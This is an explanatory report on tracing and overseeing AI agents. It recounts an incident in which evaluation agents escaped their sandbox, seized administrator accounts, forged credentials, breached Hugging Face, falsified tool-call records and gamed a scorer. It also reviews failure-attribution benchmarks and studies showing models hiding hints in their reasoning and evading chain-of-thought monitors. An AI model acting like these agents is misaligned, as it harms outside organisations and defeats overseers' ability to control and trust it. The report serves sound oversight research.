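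OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident describes an alert that a security tool raised on 27 June about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones answer. Responders traced the sweep to agents in an ExploitGym evaluation, and on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission a month earlier. The records located the activity well enough for someone to end the evaluation, but the people reading them underestimated the activity. Agents had taken administrator control of an internal package server the day before the alert.

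Their activity overloaded that server late on 4 July, and a second alert followed on 5 July. This time responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs of an administrator-level break-in. They took the server offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for this server "by design", and then removed that credential from new workloads. The incident response leaders still did not appreciate the significance of the agents' communication. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

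By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 700 agents took part, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

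Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an autonomous agent system and a log of more than 17,000 events. The company could not tell which model was behind them, or whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or a downloaded model with no safeguards. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the disclosure, but as a customer that wanted to know whether the breach had affected its data.

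At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool reported unusual identity-related requests around the package server. Responders connected them to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's own sensors, and created another administrator account. Nothing yet linked this activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI claims its newer monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach.

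OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July. Its responders had saved files from an account at an outside storage company, which the report calls Organization 1, where the agents had been keeping data and attack code. The files included Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that this was how OpenAI found out it was responsible. Hugging Face added that its own investigation had found the hostname of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July.

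### Why neither company's logs were enough

Hugging Face had an unusually full record of the attack. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces the summary of its reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters between 9 and 13 July. Many of the details came from a machine that Hugging Face did not own. The agents had taken over someone's application at Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base. While responding to the attack, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from there and matched them with its own server logs.

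This established what the agents did, often down to the individual command, but the trail of connections led to the application at Modal, not to OpenAI. Names in the record could also mislead. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face issued a correction on 30 July that said an unknown third party had set up the application and labelled it CyberGym, the name of a benchmark. The maintainers of ExploitGym had no part in running OpenAI's evaluation.

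OpenAI, by contrast, held the weights, the harness and the transcripts. The transcripts it later gave METR contain the attack itself, so OpenAI had the evidence from 11 July, but it was in a small share of tens of thousands of runs and nobody had a reason to look for it. A search for Hugging Face's name on 17 July might have found it, but OpenAI thought of itself as a possible victim.

The agents signed messages with names they had chosen, but these would not have helped much. One agent called itself PHASEONE10841, after the task it was working on. METR's investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project and learned only on their third visit that it referred to an agent. They also warn that their data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity.

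The two companies therefore traced the incident to the agents by comparing the saved files in the outside storage account with Hugging Face's list of stolen credentials. The match was strong evidence but not quite proof. Some credentials that the agents used had been exposed on the internet, where another attacker could have found them, and OpenAI's report says only that the match made it "possible" that the two companies were investigating the same incident. The hostname and the storage account made coincidence very unlikely. None of these records was designed to identify agents. If the agents had deleted the stolen credentials, or OpenAI had not asked for help in revoking them, attribution would probably have taken longer.

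### Searching for an agent across companies

In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) use the incident to illustrate a general problem they call agent attribution. The victim sees an agent's actions and the company hosting the model sees the account, but neither can link the two alone. Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can solve individual cases by combining records, much as happened here, but they worry that agents will cause incidents faster than investigators can work through them.

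One proposed way to trace an agent is to plant a canary, a distinctive signal, in something the agent is about to read. In a support conversation, this could be a made-up reference code such as RMA-7T4Q19. The agent's harness passes the message to the model, so the hosting company's log records the code with a session and an account. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, then asks the company to search its logs from a short period for the code.

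Someone running a malicious agent could strip out odd codes or paraphrase everything before it reaches the model. For these cases Chocron and colleagues use semantic canaries, which are features the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of subject, layout and style on a web page. Any one feature may be common, so the company looks for sessions that contain several. Suppose a million sessions fall within the search period and each feature appears by chance in one session in a thousand. If the features are independent, the expected number of unrelated sessions containing three of them is:

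```
1,000,000 × (1/1,000)³ = 0.001
```

Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection with simple codes when the operator isn't trying to evade them, and say that semantic canaries survive rewriting.

The method seems promising for hosted models, but it is less clear that it would have worked in July. Hugging Face would have had to plant the canary during the attack and then ask every plausible company to search for it. OpenAI would have found it only by searching its internal evaluations as well as its customers' sessions. The method also requires the hosting company to keep its logs for a time, which a zero-retention contract may forbid. If an agent's operator runs a downloaded model on private hardware, there is no hosting company to keep a log. Hugging Face could not exclude this possibility when it made its disclosure.

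### What shutting down took

OpenAI could not locate all the agents' work just by knowing that ExploitGym was responsible. In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six pods (groups of containers that run together) that the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made. None of these would have appeared on a list of the evaluation runs that OpenAI had started.

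Ending the runs would not have been enough, because the agents had left signing-key material behind. On 19 July, in a separate evaluation, agents built on a different internal model found this material and used it to create a new administrator credential for themselves. They could create another whenever they needed one, so deleting any single account would not have kept them out for long.

This is a problem for the usual ways of stopping agents. Woollacott reports in *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* that 49% of organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey disable an agent's identity or revoke its tokens, and 42% shut down the computing environment where it runs. Revoking a token does little against an agent that can forge another. OpenAI resorted to much broader measures. It blocked ExploitGym from running, began rebuilding the compromised cluster,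 initially cut off all outbound network access from its research workloads, and removed the package server from that environment.

The model itself took longer to shut down. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using the research model's family were shut down, and OpenAI had locked the weights. Two days later, it stopped all training and inference related to the model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it shut down one more checkpoint from the family, a saved version of the weights that was still receiving a little traffic. OpenAI's inventory of running models had still been incomplete nine days after attribution, even though it had direct access to its own machines.

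OpenAI has since said that it is developing a tool to find and halt evaluations across the company by workload type, agent type or evaluation task. Such a tool could stop many runs without anyone first identifying the responsible instance, if the register it searches includes every run. It would still miss pods and accounts that agents had created for themselves unless it also tracked those.

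## Can a reader find the fault in a transcript?

Once the bank has found the run that closed Martin Keller's account, somebody has to read its trace. The trace has only six spans, and the mistake in span 4 is easy to see with the opt-in fields switched on. Most transcripts are far longer. A company with thousands of failed runs can't pay people to read them all, so researchers have mostly tested whether language models can read them instead.

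In a task called failure attribution, a model receives the transcript of a failed run and must name the agent at fault and the step (one agent's turn) where it went wrong. Researchers compare its answer with a label from human experts.

### Who&When and TRAIL

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset for this task. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents take turns working on a question. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each for one question, and their runs have at most ten steps. The other runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and have between 5 and 130 steps.

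The definition of a fault is counterfactual. Write Z = 1 if a run fails and Z = 0 if it succeeds. Suppose someone replaces the action at step t with a correct one and lets the later steps adjust. The mistake at step t is decisive if:

```
Z(original run) = 1   and   Z(run with step t corrected) = 0
```

If a run contains several decisive mistakes, the earliest one gets the label. The experts judged this by reading the logs, without rerunning the agents.

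Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to find the mistake in a log. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it reported a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log more likely to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log was best for identifying the agent that made the mistake, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Reading one step at a time was best for identifying the step, but averaged only 14.2%. On the short runs, random guessing would have found the right step 19.1% of the time, more often than GPT-4o did when it read the whole log.

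GPT-4o, reading the short runs step by step, found 25.5% of the faulty steps when it was told the correct answer to the agents' question and 15.3% when it wasn't. The lower figure is more relevant to overseers, who seldom have the correct answer. On the longest Magentic-One runs, with 93 steps or more, all three methods found close to 0% of the faulty steps.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a different task, finding every error in a trace and identifying its type. Human annotators marked 841 errors in its 148 traces, which follow OpenTelemetry's format. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a location accuracy of 55% on traces of agents answering questions and 24% on traces of agents repairing code. When it had to get both the location and the type right, its accuracy fell to 18% and 5%. The coding traces averaged about 617,000 tokens, and three of the eight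 models could not process them.

An overseer looking for a serious error in such a trace would also have to pick it out from several minor ones. TRAIL's traces average between five and six errors each. About 42% of the errors were formatting errors or failures to follow an instruction, and nearly half of those had little effect on the run.

### Why the agent is easier to name than the step

Each step belongs to one agent, so anyone who names the right step has also named the right agent. Naming the right agent doesn't identify the step, because an agent may have taken dozens of steps. There are also fewer agents than steps to choose from. In the Magentic-One runs, guessing at random picks the right agent 12% of the time and the right step 4% of the time.

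Agents' roles also help a reader narrow the search. If a run failed because it used the wrong web page, the agent that browses the web is an obvious place to look, even before the reader knows which visit went wrong. To find the visit, the reader has to compare what the agent saw with what it did next, possibly many times.

Identifying the agent at fault is enough for some purposes. When Zhang and colleagues added up the answers for all the Magentic-One runs, each of the three methods correctly picked the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault, although many individual answers were wrong. A developer could use that result to decide which agent to improve, but the bank couldn't use it to explain what happened to Martin Keller's account.

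### Why the first visible error may not be the cause

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which agents had to count the films that appear in two rankings. At step 19 the agents answered five, but the correct answer was six. One agent had fetched a correct table at step 12, with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, another agent left that film out and counted the one below it instead. The total at step 19 follows correctly from the faulty comparison at step 16, so a reader who sees the wrong answer has to work backwards to find the cause.

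A reader can also place the fault too early, by blaming the first mistake in the log. Agents make many mistakes that they or other agents later correct. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent is supposed to check it, the run can still recover, so the paper places the fault at the step where the checker misses the invention.

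Chen and colleagues' definition can conflict with the one in Who&When. Suppose the bank adds a second agent that must compare the name on an account with the customer's name before any closure, and this agent approves the closure of account 4417. The decisive mistake under the Who&When definition is still the tool call that named 4417, because correcting it would have prevented the harm, whereas under Chen and colleagues' definition it is the approval. The bank would want to know about both mistakes, since it could improve either agent. But a method that finds one of them will score zero on a test where the other is the correct answer, so accuracy figures from different datasets are hard to compare.

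### The best results of 2026

The highest scores on Who&When come from DeFA, a method Deng and colleagues published in October 2026. In DeFA, a language model first maps which earlier outputs each step used, such as a retrieved number used in a calculation. It then lists the steps that may have broken the task's requirements, and traces where each one got its information and whether later steps adopted or corrected its result. Finally, for each plausible cause, it assesses whether the agent could have acted correctly at that point and whether doing so would have saved the run. If a log is too long to process at once, the model reads one segment in full alongside summaries of the rest.

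With GLM-5.2, DeFA identified the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When runs and the right step in 52.7%. When the same model read the whole log with a simple prompt, it found the right step in 17.9%, so most of the improvement since 2025 seems to come from the procedure rather than from newer models. DeFA chooses a step and then names the agent that took it, so in about a fifth of the runs it identified the right agent but the wrong step.

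An overseer may not need the exact step if the method points to the right part of the log. Allowing an error of up to three steps raises DeFA's accuracy to 71.7%, but the simple prompt then reaches 68.5%. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the simple prompt does better than DeFA on this measure. These figures make every method look more accurate than it is, because three steps either side can cover seven steps of a ten-step run. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues left the short runs out of their own test of near misses. On the Magentic-One runs alone, the best of their three methods came within five steps of the fault 43% of the time.

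Deng and colleagues also combine their results for the short and long runs, although the long ones are harder. *FALAT* (2026) gives separate figures for an earlier method, which found the right step in 46.0% of the short runs but only 29.1% of the long Magentic-One runs. DeFA may well have a similar gap.

DeFA does much better on Who&When Pro, a newer and larger dataset, where it found the right step in 80.3% of a sample of 300 runs. But the newer test seems easier, since the simple prompt's accuracy with GLM-5.2 also rises, from 17.9% on Who&When to 69.7% on the Pro sample.

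*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) offers a likely reason. Who&When Pro creates its faults by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and letting the run continue. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that scores the words of each step separately. Because it cannot compare steps, it should miss an error such as an agent announcing that a book is ready to put away when an earlier step says the agent hasn't found one. Yet it picked the right step in all 311 runs of one agent system in the dataset and in about 95% of the runs of another. The planted faults evidently differ in wording from the steps around them.

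In the first of these systems, the agent's reasoning also stopped after the planted fault. Language models that Xu and Gao trained on the dataset's labels scored almost 100%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps and left the fault where it was, their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. Three models without this training scored only 56% to 59% at first, but two of them lost at most nine points in the same test.

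DeFA did not train on the labels, so it can't have learned this shortcut from them, but it could still benefit from the odd wording of planted faults. In another dataset, Xu and Gao found that a classifier reading one turn at a time located 66% of planted faults but 20% of natural ones, although the subjects of the tasks may explain part of the difference. For faults that agents make on their own, 52.7% is probably a better guide to DeFA's accuracy than 80.3%, although that figure also comes from DeFA's designers.

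| Test | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, average of the two kinds of run | GPT-4o, best method for each column (Zhang and colleagues) | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, short runs | *FALAT* | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One runs | *FALAT* | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| Who&When, all runs | DeFA (Deng and colleagues) | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, sample | DeFA (Deng and colleagues) | 85.4% | 80.3% |

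Progress on long, realistic traces is less clear. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, tested on 143 of TRAIL's traces, came within two steps of the labelled fault in 18% of them and never identified the exact step. A current model would presumably score higher, but GPT-4o itself did much better on Who&When.

### What the log has to contain

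The logs in the Who&When dataset contain what the agents wrote but not the instructions and messages they received. Chen and colleagues estimate that a developer could not reliably find the fault from these logs in at least 21% of the dataset's runs. Their own dataset, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with complete inputs and outputs, and they measured the effect of leaving out some of this information.

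With the full trace, a language model that could search the record named the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. Without the inputs and the description of the system, its accuracy fell to 54% for agents and 17% for steps. The loss is proportionally much greater for steps because a reader needs to know what information an agent had to judge whether its next action was a mistake. A deployer that keeps only OpenTelemetry's default fields would have even less information than the model had in this test.

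Chen and colleagues also let the model restart the agents from a suspected step to see whether a different action changed the outcome. This helped it find the faulty step in six more of the 220 runs.

Missing reasoning can matter even more. When Xu and Gao removed the agents' written reasoning from the 311 runs, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 58.8% to about 15%, and two other models' accuracy fell by similar amounts. The planted faults in those runs were mostly visible in the reasoning, so the effect is probably smaller for natural faults. But a customer who receives only a short summary of an agent's reasoning, or an encrypted copy, will probably find fewer faults than the developer could.

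### How well people read transcripts

The best evidence about human readers comes from the experts who labelled these datasets. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours on the 184 runs in Who&When, or about 27 minutes per run. They had to visit web pages themselves to judge whether an agent had missed something there. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and they sometimes disagreed when they reviewed one another's doubtful cases.

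TRAIL's annotators, who had experience in software engineering and debugging, spent 30 to 40 minutes on each trace. The question-answering traces average about 287,000 tokens, or roughly 215,000 words, which would take over 14 hours to read at 250 words a minute, so the human labels must come from selective reading. A skilled reader would know to skip much of this text, which is formatting or repetition, since a harness resends the conversation with each request.

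For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues measured how far experts agreed before they discussed their answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between readers with the amount expected by chance:

```
alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)
```

The experts' agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step. An alpha of 0.64 means they disagreed about 36% as much as they would have by chance. Like the models, they had more difficulty with the step than with the agent.

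None of this evidence comes from a controlled experiment on overseers. The experts knew that every run had failed, and nobody hid a known fault in a log to see how often they would find it. Their agreed labels were treated as the correct answers, so the datasets can't be used to measure how accurate the experts were. The experts also looked for faults that spoiled an answer, not for harm done by agents that appeared to succeed, as the bank's agent did. An overseer who had less expertise and didn't know that a run had failed would probably do worse.

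People are also beginning to rely on models for the labels. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators labelled 486 long runs with suggestions from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The models were given the task's specification and the details of the failure, so their suggestions were better informed than a guess from the transcript alone. But if the annotators tended to accept these suggestions, a high score on this dataset may partly reflect agreement with other models.

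### Searching many transcripts

An overseer often doesn't know which transcript to read. A text search takes the least compute and works well when the overseer knows what words to look for. Other tools use AI models to read the transcripts and report on them. *TraceSIR* (2026) describes a system of three agents that shorten each trace, diagnose what went wrong, and combine the findings from many runs into one report. The quality of its reports depends on the underlying models, and the system is designed for a moderate number of runs. A very large collection might require summaries of summaries, which could introduce more errors.

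Investigators faced a collection of that kind after the July 2026 incident, in which agents under internal evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days there over three visits and worked with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw chains of thought, and over 70,000 messages and files that agents exchanged on an unsanctioned message board.

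OpenAI chose the transcripts by text search. For the first two visits, it searched for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain, and supplied about 285 transcripts. A search like this is likely to miss agents that helped plan the attack but didn't carry it out. For the third visit, OpenAI searched instead for the location of the message board and found 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the earlier set. The investigators revised their account substantially after each return visit.

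### 65,000 hours of reading

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, the arithmetic is discouraging:

```
1,000,000 tokens ≈ 750,000 words
750,000 words ÷ 250 words per minute = 3,000 minutes = 50 hours
1,300 transcripts × 50 hours = 65,000 hours
```

One person reading 2,000 hours a year would need more than 32 years to finish the text. If the three investigators had each read for ten hours a day during their six days on site, they would have finished about 0.3% of it.

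The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed many other agents. They estimate that this used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided free. By the last visit, OpenAI had raised their limit to 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, the model could in principle process 1,300 transcripts of a million tokens each in just over three minutes. 65,000 hours of human reading would have cost at least $1.2 million at the rate TRAIL paid its annotators, which works out at $19 to $25 an hour. Money was therefore a smaller obstacle than time, and the investigators say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

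The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked what they could, but individual messages were hard to interpret without a lot of context, and the agents often failed to highlight the most important findings in their reports. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators did not notice some of these errors for some time, and they expect that others remain.

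Summaries could also mislead without containing a false statement. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first write-up might have made the episode sound too concerning. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and worries that this made the agents in the incident look more innocent, or more impressive, than they were.

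GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, so Kolt's warning that a watching agent can fail in the same way as the agent it watches applies directly. The investigators did not catch the model lying in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

Counts from AI models that read transcripts depend heavily on how the question is worded, even though they would look equally precise on a dashboard. One search found that at least 20% of the agents had shown a clear interest in altering their own records, while earlier searches with looser criteria found around 50%. The investigators think 20% is too low, because the model doing the search seems to have interpreted its instructions narrowly.

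AI reading can still be useful despite these problems. An overseer can check a claim about one message by opening that message, so errors in such claims are fairly easy to correct once somebody looks. A claim that something never happened is much harder to check, because it depends on the AI having missed nothing in all 1,300 transcripts.

### Gaps in the record

Even better readers would have had incomplete records, because the transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct them. When hundreds of agents are sharing information, an investigator needs to know whether one agent acted before or after another posted a message. The investigators estimated the times themselves and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls.

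To estimate how much activity was missing from the transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts held a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. Some transcripts appeared to end early, and others had lost material when an agent's container reset. With a sample of 100, an estimate near 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. The test covered only the message board, so it can't measure how much of the agents' other activity is missing.

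A transcript that records 90% of a system's actions is enough to describe the general course of events, but it is less reliable for tracing a particular cause. If an explanation depends on five actions, each with a 90% chance of being recorded, and the gaps are independent, the chance that all five are recorded is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Real gaps probably cluster, which would leave some chains of events complete and others missing many actions.

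The investigators also found falsified tool-call records in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small tests. They saw no sign that agents had altered stored transcripts afterwards, but could not rule it out. More careful falsification would have been harder to detect, so overseers may need to check a capable agent's transcripts against records that the agent could not reach.

The transcripts still supported a fairly detailed account of what the agents did. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. But the investigators cannot answer some simple questions, such as why a large share of the runs ended at about the same moment early on 12 July. The explanation may well be in the logs of the machines that ran the agents rather than in anything the agents wrote.

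### Faults that belong to no single step

The idea of a decisive mistake also fits the July incident poorly. Failure attribution assumes that correcting one action would have changed the outcome, which may not be true of any action when hundreds of agents are pursuing the same end. According to OpenAI, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandboxes on 9 July. Correcting one would still have left the other with that access. Under the Who&When definition, neither action need count as decisive, although an overseer would want to know about both.

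Tracing the coordination between agents did not show that a single agent was responsible for the incident, though one was clearly important. METR identified an agent that assigned work to many others and estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 runs that the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work from this agent, directly or indirectly.

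Part of the cause lay outside the agents. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. METR thinks that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat, and that the shared package server then let them find each other. A developer could fix the tasks and the server without changing any agent's behaviour at any step. TRAIL has categories for faults in an agent's tools and environment, but every label in Who&When identifies an agent and a step.

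## Does the agent's written reasoning show why it acted?

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. That is a claim about motive, and the investigators based it partly on the agents' chains of thought. The bank would face the same problem on a smaller scale if it obtained the 268 reasoning tokens from span 4 and found that the model had written that 4417 was Maria Keller's account. That sentence could record the mistake that led to the closure, or it could be a plausible statement the model wrote after something else had already determined its choice.

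### When writing is part of the cause

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give a technical reason to take such sentences seriously. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass each token up through a fixed stack of layers. A result from an upper layer can't go back down to a lower one unless the model writes it as a token, which then enters at the bottom of the stack. So if a calculation needs more successive steps than the layers can carry out in one pass, the model has to write some of the intermediate results as tokens. A model that had to apply 200 transactions to a balance, each depending on the last, would probably have to write some balances along the way, and an error in one of them would carry through to the answer.

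Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud. They distinguish it from a propensity to do so, where a model writes out its reasoning even though it could do the task without writing it. This habit has helped overseers, since models have written things like "Let's hack" before cheating on tasks, but nothing forces a model to keep it.

Even on hard tasks, the argument shows only that some of the reasoning must pass through the text. The text might omit the incriminating part, and people might not understand what they read. Korbak and colleagues think people usually can understand it, because models first learn language from human writing. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures on tasks where the models needed their written reasoning, though it tested only harmless behaviours and fairly small models, with at most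 31 billion weights.

Researchers can test whether written reasoning affects a model's answer by altering the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues (2023), as summarised in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), cut Claude models' reasoning short, reworded it or added mistakes to it, then checked whether the answers changed. The effect varied widely between tasks. Choosing between two account numbers is easy, so the bank can't assume its agent needed to write anything before it picked 4417.

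### Faithfulness and monitorability

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer or action. It is monitorable if a reader can use it to predict or detect the behaviour of interest.

Either property can occur without the other. Suppose the bank's agent writes "the customer is in a hurry" before most of its wrongful closures, although hurry doesn't affect which account it picks. The sentence is a false explanation, but a monitor could still use it to find runs worth checking. An agent could also record its true reasons in shorthand that nobody else can follow. Monitorability also depends on the reader, because a more capable monitor may learn more from the same reasoning.

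METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be informative enough for monitoring without being completely faithful. METR prefers to treat it as a scratchpad the model uses for memory and planning rather than as the model's account of itself. This seems right for a developer watching thousands of runs, who can tolerate some false explanations if the monitor still catches most of the misbehaviour. It helps the bank less, because the bank has to explain a single closure to Martin Keller.

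### The hint experiments

Nobody can observe a model's reasons directly, so researchers plant a cause and see whether the model mentions it. Yanda Chen and other researchers at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young, they added hints to multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, MMLU and GPQA. The six kinds of hint included a user's suggested answer, a visual pattern and improperly obtained information. When a hint changed the model's answer, the researchers checked whether the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought.

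Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that disclosed it, so a long explanation is not necessarily complete. The Anthropic researchers also tested models that had learned to exploit hints through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results. These models disclosed exploiting the hints less than 2% of the time.

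Both models date from early 2025. Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, and hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. The disclosure rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Small differences between models mean little, however, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

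A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. The first figure probably overstates disclosure, because a keyword can appear without the model admitting that the hint influenced it. Still, someone who saw only the answers would have missed most of the evidence.

How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. In a study of logic puzzles that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when researchers haven't planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary prompts and looked for inconsistencies, such as a model reasoning its way to the same answer for two questions that should have opposite answers. Models trained to reason at length did better than others but were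 still not entirely faithful.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. A model's computation is spread across many places at once, so any short verbal account of it must leave things out. In some of the models they studied, more than half of the chains of thought that the hint test had flagged counted as faithful on other measures. With a larger reasoning budget, disclosure of the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings.

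Their objection weakens the claim that these models were giving false accounts of themselves, but it doesn't help an overseer much. If the bank needs to know whether a planted instruction influenced its agent, it can't find out from a chain of thought that leaves the instruction out, even if the rest is true.

### Reading reasoning against reading actions

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) compared how much a monitor learns from a model's reasoning and from its actions. It used three types of evaluation, 13 evaluations in all, covering 24 environments. In intervention evaluations, as in the hint experiments, researchers change something in the agent's surroundings, and the monitor has to detect whether the change affected the agent's behaviour. In process evaluations, the monitor has to identify the steps the model took, for example on a maths problem that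 can be solved only with certain theorems. In outcome-property evaluations, the monitor has to predict something that researchers can check independently, such as whether a coding agent cheated.

The main score combines two rates:

```
g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate
```

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the same score, which it defines as the share of cheating runs the monitor catches multiplied by the share of honest runs it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating runs and clears 80% of the honest ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores zero because it clears no honest runs.

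In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that read only actions and final outputs. They also gained more from extra computing time. But results differed between behaviours, and monitors did very poorly on one test of sycophancy, in which a model shifts its answer to please the user.

OpenAI varied how much effort models put into reasoning and found that they were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Anthropic researchers' finding that unfaithful reasoning was longer, because they compared chains of thought that mentioned the hint with those that didn't. OpenAI also found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could match a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor, but this took more computing, which OpenAI called a monitorability tax.

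OpenAI found no meaningful loss of monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs, but warned that much larger runs might give a different result. It also warned that its tests might not predict how well monitors detect misbehaviour in real use. OpenAI tested mostly its own models, but it has since released part of the test suite so that others can run it.

### GPT-6 Astra

Nine months later, on 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. At the time, the company acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the measurements.

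In the first set of tests, which did not encourage the model to evade anyone, monitors that saw only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Monitors that saw everything, including tool calls and their results, also did worse. Most of the gap came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, and sometimes almost none. In two environments, the gap remained even when the reasoning was long. In those environments, researchers' changes to the input shifted Astra's answers, but Astra gave reasons that looked independent of the change, much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done with hints.

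Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. Part of the difference reflects real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often cited what had influenced them. But in one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored as more monitorable because it hid them less skilfully.

The system card also includes results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Several of the measurements concern whether Astra needs its written reasoning and how far it can control what it writes:

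| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed an instruction about its reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters (OpenAI, chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeyed such an instruction (UK AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem solved half the time without written reasoning (UK AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate underperformance that a monitor caught from the reasoning alone, when the model had orders to evade it (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

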